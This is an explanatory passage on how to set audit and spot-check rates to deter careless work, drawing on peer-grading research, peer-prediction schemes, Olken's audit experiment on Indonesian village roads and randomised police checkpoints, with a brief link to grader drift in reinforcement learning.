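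In both studies the items to be labelled stayed the same, so the weak labels that Mallen and Belrose used were no less accurate at the end of training than at the beginning. In reinforcement learning, a grader's scores become less accurate as training goes on, so a firm that can pay for enough expert verdicts to train a good grader at the start still has to keep some for later.

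## Spot checks on people who know they may be checked

Audits can deter careless marking as well as correct it, as with the paralegals in the first section. Researchers have worked out how many audits it takes to deter carelessness in peer grading, where students mark each other's essays and teaching assistants re-mark a few of them. The student's mark is the proxy, the teaching assistant's mark is the verdict, and the student decides how carefully to read.

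*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses a student's decision about how carefully to evaluate an essay. The student can read it properly, which takes effort and gives real information about its quality, or glance at its length and formatting, which take no effort to check but may be unrelated to quality.

### The minimum audit rate

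Let c be the cost of reading an essay properly, measured in points of the student's own grade, and let q be the audit probability. If an assistant audits the essay, the student can expect H points after careful work and L points after careless work. If nobody audits it, the student gets a fixed number of points, W, either way. The expected payoffs are

careful: qH + (1 − q)W − c

careless: qL + (1 − q)W.

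The term with W is the same in both lines, so careful work pays when

q × (H − L) > c.

If careful reading takes effort worth 1 point, and a careless student who is audited ends up 20 points worse off than a careful one, the audit rate has to exceed 5%. At 10%, a careless student loses an average of 2 points to save effort worth 1. At 4%, the average loss is only 0.8 points, so a student who cares only about points will stop reading. Above 5%, careful work is the better choice whatever the other students do, which makes it what game theorists call a *dominant strategy*.

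The 5% figure assumes that an audit always distinguishes careful from careless work. Suppose a student loses 20 points whenever their mark differs from the assistant's, and half of the essays deserve a pass. A careful student agrees with the assistant 90% of the time, and a student who guesses agrees 50% of the time. The guesser loses an average of 20 × 0.4 = 8 more points per audited essay, so the minimum audit rate rises to 12.5%.

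Guessing is harder to deter when most essays deserve the same mark. If 80% deserve a pass, a student who passes everything agrees with the assistant 80% of the time, so the payoff difference falls to 2 and the minimum rate rises to 50%. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) reports that, in practice, reviewers had little reason to do the work when they could easily guess the grades. In its worked example, the instructor has to check each reviewer with a probability of at least one half. This doesn't require rereading half the essays, because rereading one essay a reviewer marked is enough to check that reviewer. If each student marks five of 200 essays, an instructor who rereads 26 random essays has about a 50% chance of checking any given student.

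A harsher penalty lowers the minimum audit rate. In the example with a 50% guess, raising the penalty from 20 points to 80 would cut the rate from 12.5% to about 3%. But penalties usually have a limit. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most real applications can withhold a reward for bad work but cannot charge people for it. If a student can lose at most 5 points on an essay, the payoff difference is 5 × 0.4 = 2, and staff have to audit half of the essays. If the limit is 2 points, the difference is 0.8, so careful work would not be worth the effort even if staff audited every essay.

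Staff can then try to make each audit more revealing. In *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a peer-grading system, a teaching assistant first marks the essay with the rubric the students used, then grades the students' reviews on a ten-point scale. A student who guessed the right mark can still lose points for an empty review. If reading the reviews doubled the points that an audited student loses by being careless, it would halve the minimum audit rate needed to make careful work worthwhile.

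### Paying students to agree

An alternative to expensive teaching assistants is *peer prediction*, which rewards students for agreeing with each other, so nobody has to know the right answer. But the best way to match other students' marks is to mark the way they do, whether they read carefully or go by formatting.

In the example where half of the essays deserve a pass, suppose that on unaudited essays a student earns 10 points for matching another student's mark, instead of a fixed amount. Two careful students, each right 90% of the time and making independent errors, agree on 82% of essays. Students who pass tidy essays and fail untidy ones always agree with each other, because they all see the same formatting. Without audits, careful students earn an average of 8.2 points, or 7.2 after subtracting 1 for effort, while students who go by formatting earn 10.

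Either habit can last once the whole class has adopted it. If formatting is unrelated to quality, a student who goes by formatting in a careful class earns only 5, and a careful student in a class that goes by formatting keeps only 4. But the students would all be better off if they all went by formatting.

Audits can reverse this, but they now have to outweigh the agreement reward as well as the effort. Careful work gains 8 points on an audited essay and loses 1.8 points of agreement reward on an unaudited one. It becomes the better habit for the whole class when

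8q > 1 + 1.8 × (1 − q),

which requires an audit rate of about 29%. Even then, a class that already goes by formatting may continue, because a student who breaks away alone loses 5 points on every unaudited essay. Making that worthwhile takes a rate of about 46%. If unaudited essays simply earn a fixed amount, 12.5% is enough, whatever the rest of the class does.

Gao and colleagues prove that this result holds more generally. Suppose that, if there were no audits and careful marking took no extra effort, marking by the low-effort signal would be stable and leave every student at least as well off as careful marking. Then a scheme that rewards agreement needs at least as many audits to make careful marking the best outcome for everyone as plain spot checks need to make it a dominant strategy. They found that this condition held for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't need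 to know the distribution of marks in advance.

Some of those schemes subtract the agreement two students would reach by chance, estimated from their marks on different essays. This removes the reward for passing every essay, since students who do so agree just as often on different essays as on the same one. Formatting varies from essay to essay, so in the example the subtraction takes 5 points from both habits and leaves the gap of 1.8 unchanged. No scheme that uses only the students' marks can fully solve this problem, because the marks don't show whether students agree about quality or about something else. Gao and colleagues can therefore always construct a case in which the low-effort signal earns more points.

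The evidence from experiments with people is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. They also report that their own system, which used spot checks and a fixed reward for unaudited work, worked well in a large class over three years.

### Assumptions and a reply

The theorem assumes that students care only about their average payoff and use the same approach for every essay. It also assumes that the scheme's operator wants to minimise audits and doesn't mind how many points it hands out. In the main analysis, the easy signal takes no effort, is identical for all students and is unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues say that their results extend to signals that take some effort and match less closely across students. The comparison also requires careful marking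 to be the best outcome for the whole class. If students would keep marking carefully out of habit, agreement rewards could sustain this with few audits or, as in the example, none.

The paper's subtitle is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", and Xu and colleagues dispute that as a general claim. They give three reasons why the result depends on the model:

- Gao and colleagues add up separate rewards for each task. Ranking the workers and paying by rank often motivates them more cheaply.
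- They fix the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward halves the minimum audit rate, so the rate says little unless something limits the rewards.
- They assume that everyone who makes no effort sees the same signal.

Xu and colleagues measure the usefulness of a peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks an operator would have to audit to motivate workers equally well. They simulated 500 tasks and 50 workers paid by rank, with five workers on each task. At a target of 60% of full effort, two simple agreement schemes motivated workers as well as auditing more than 60% of the tasks would, and three others did as well as auditing slightly less than half. All the schemes were much weaker when effort was low, because a worker's score then depended on matching other workers' noisy answers.

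In this simulation, however, workers who made no effort answered randomly and independently. They had no formatting to agree on, so the simulation doesn't test the case that worried Gao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism may still be strong, because many real settings have shared signals that take little effort to observe. Agreement rewards therefore look promising where careless people make unrelated mistakes, but they look risky if everyone can take the same shortcut.

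### Audits of Indonesian village roads

The formula for the minimum rate assumes that people weigh expected gains and losses. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit changes behaviour when officials handle real money. His experiment covered 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900. A village team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported the spending, so it could claim for materials it never bought.

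Normally the government's audit agency visited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected some villages to be told that the agency would certainly audit them. They learned this after receiving the funds but before construction began. He randomised by subdistrict, a group of neighbouring villages, because officials might expect auditors in the next village to visit theirs too. The announcement went to 283 villages, and 325 did not receive it. Criminal prosecution was rare, but the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

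To measure missing money, Olken sent his own engineers to both groups of villages after construction. They dug ten square holes, 40 centimetres wide, at random places in each road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. From this, Olken estimated what each road had cost and compared it with what the village had reported. Some sand always blows away, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to find out how much normally disappears.

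In villages without the announcement, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit, a difference of 8.5 percentage points (p = 0.058). The difference was 9.1 points (p = 0.034) when smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls were included. One way of adjusting for how the villages were grouped reduced the estimate for roads alone to 4.8 points (p = 0.12) but left the broader estimate at 9.0. Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight points. The difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's percentage, which depends on how well the test roads captured normal losses.

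The improvement came from the threat of an audit, not from repairs that auditors ordered. Auditors visited some villages during construction to show that the threat was real, but missing spending fell by a similar amount in villages they visited only after the engineers had finished measuring.

Officials may have made up for some of the lost income by giving jobs to relatives. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road than in the other villages, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. Olken takes this as suggestive evidence of favouritism rather than a wish for trustworthy workers, because people with many social ties, who might also be trustworthy, did not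 gain jobs in the same way.

Almost a fifth of the spending was still missing when an audit was certain. In the formula, q was 1, but the payoff difference was small. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures, such as missing receipts or an incomplete ledger, and rarely proved theft. Punishment depended largely on public embarrassment and lost votes. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

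The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a guaranteed one, so it doesn't show how well a rate of 10% or 20% would work. Olken suggests that a rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit at much lower cost. Even auditing every village appeared worthwhile, since an audit cost about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468. But he warns that officials might learn to bribe auditors who returned regularly.

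Olken separately tried to strengthen villagers' supervision by inviting hundreds of them to the meetings where officials explained the spending. This had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found a large effect in villages without the announced audit, but none in villages with one. They argue that people may leave the monitoring to the auditors once an audit is certain. Audits can therefore displace other checks as well as add to them.

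### Why the checks should be hard to predict

Spot checks lose their effect if students know in advance which essays the assistants will reread, just as the lawyer's checks do if the paralegals know which work will be checked. Announcing an audit doesn't cause this problem when everything is audited, as on the Indonesian roads. Staff who can check only some of the work have to keep their selection secret until the work is finished.

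In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned police stations in Rajasthan, India, to hold drunk-driving checkpoints either always where the police expected to catch the most offenders or in rotation among three locations. Where the checkpoints rotated, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed in one place made no statistically significant difference. Drivers had learned about the checkpoints and responded strategically. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017) reports that, according to the fitted model, the best policy would place half of the checks on roads that had less offending beforehand.

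Focusing audits on suspicious cases can weaken deterrence for the same reason. Suppose a class writes 1,000 essays, students need an audit rate of at least 12.5% for careful marking to be worthwhile, and assistants can reread 150 essays. If the assistants choose at random, the rate is 15% and careful marking is worthwhile on every essay. But suppose 200 essays are on a difficult topic, where students' marks have been unreliable, and the assistants use half of their audits on those. The rate rises to 37.5% for the difficult topic and falls to 9.4% for the other 800 essays. Students can see each essay's topic, so they stop reading those 800 carefully.

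For measuring quality, that allocation is right under the square-root rule if residuals on the difficult topic are four times as spread out as on the other 800 essays and the students do not react. If they do react, the old residuals no longer describe their marks on those 800 essays. The assistants can avoid this problem by first auditing every recognisable kind of essay at the minimum rate. That takes 100 audits for the 800 ordinary essays and leaves 50 for the difficult topic, a rate of 25%.

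Aiming spot checks at work that reviewers disagree about carries a similar risk. *Mechanical TA 2* assigns spot checks at random by default, but teaching assistants can add others, for example where reviewers disagree. If these added checks were the only ones, students who all graded on formatting would agree with each other and so never be audited.

The audit probability can safely depend on the student's mark if it is high enough for every mark that a careless student might give. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies rules of this kind. Suppose that 80% of essays deserve a pass, careful students always agree with the assistant, and a student loses 20 points for a wrong mark that an assistant finds. A student who passes everything is wrong 20% of the time, so passes need a 25% audit rate to deter this. A student who fails everything is wrong 80% of the time,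 so 6.25% is enough for fails. The assistants then reread about 21% of the essays instead of 25%. Most of their audits go to ordinary passes, which look the least suspicious, because if they audited only fails, a student could pass everything without risking a penalty.

When there are too few audits to reach the minimum rate everywhere, announcing where some of them will fall can work better than keeping them secret. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) argues that when a tax authority has few auditors, random audits may be so unlikely that people cheat on every item. If the authority announces which items it will certainly audit, it can deter cheating on those. In the class with 1,000 essays, 50 random audits give a rate of 5%, which is below the minimum of 12.5% and deters nobody. If the assistants announce that all 50 will fall on one assignment with 300 essays,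 the rate there rises to about 17%, and students mark that assignment carefully. They still mark the other 700 essays carelessly. Announcing audits helps less if people can move their cheating to places without audits, as drivers can by taking another road.
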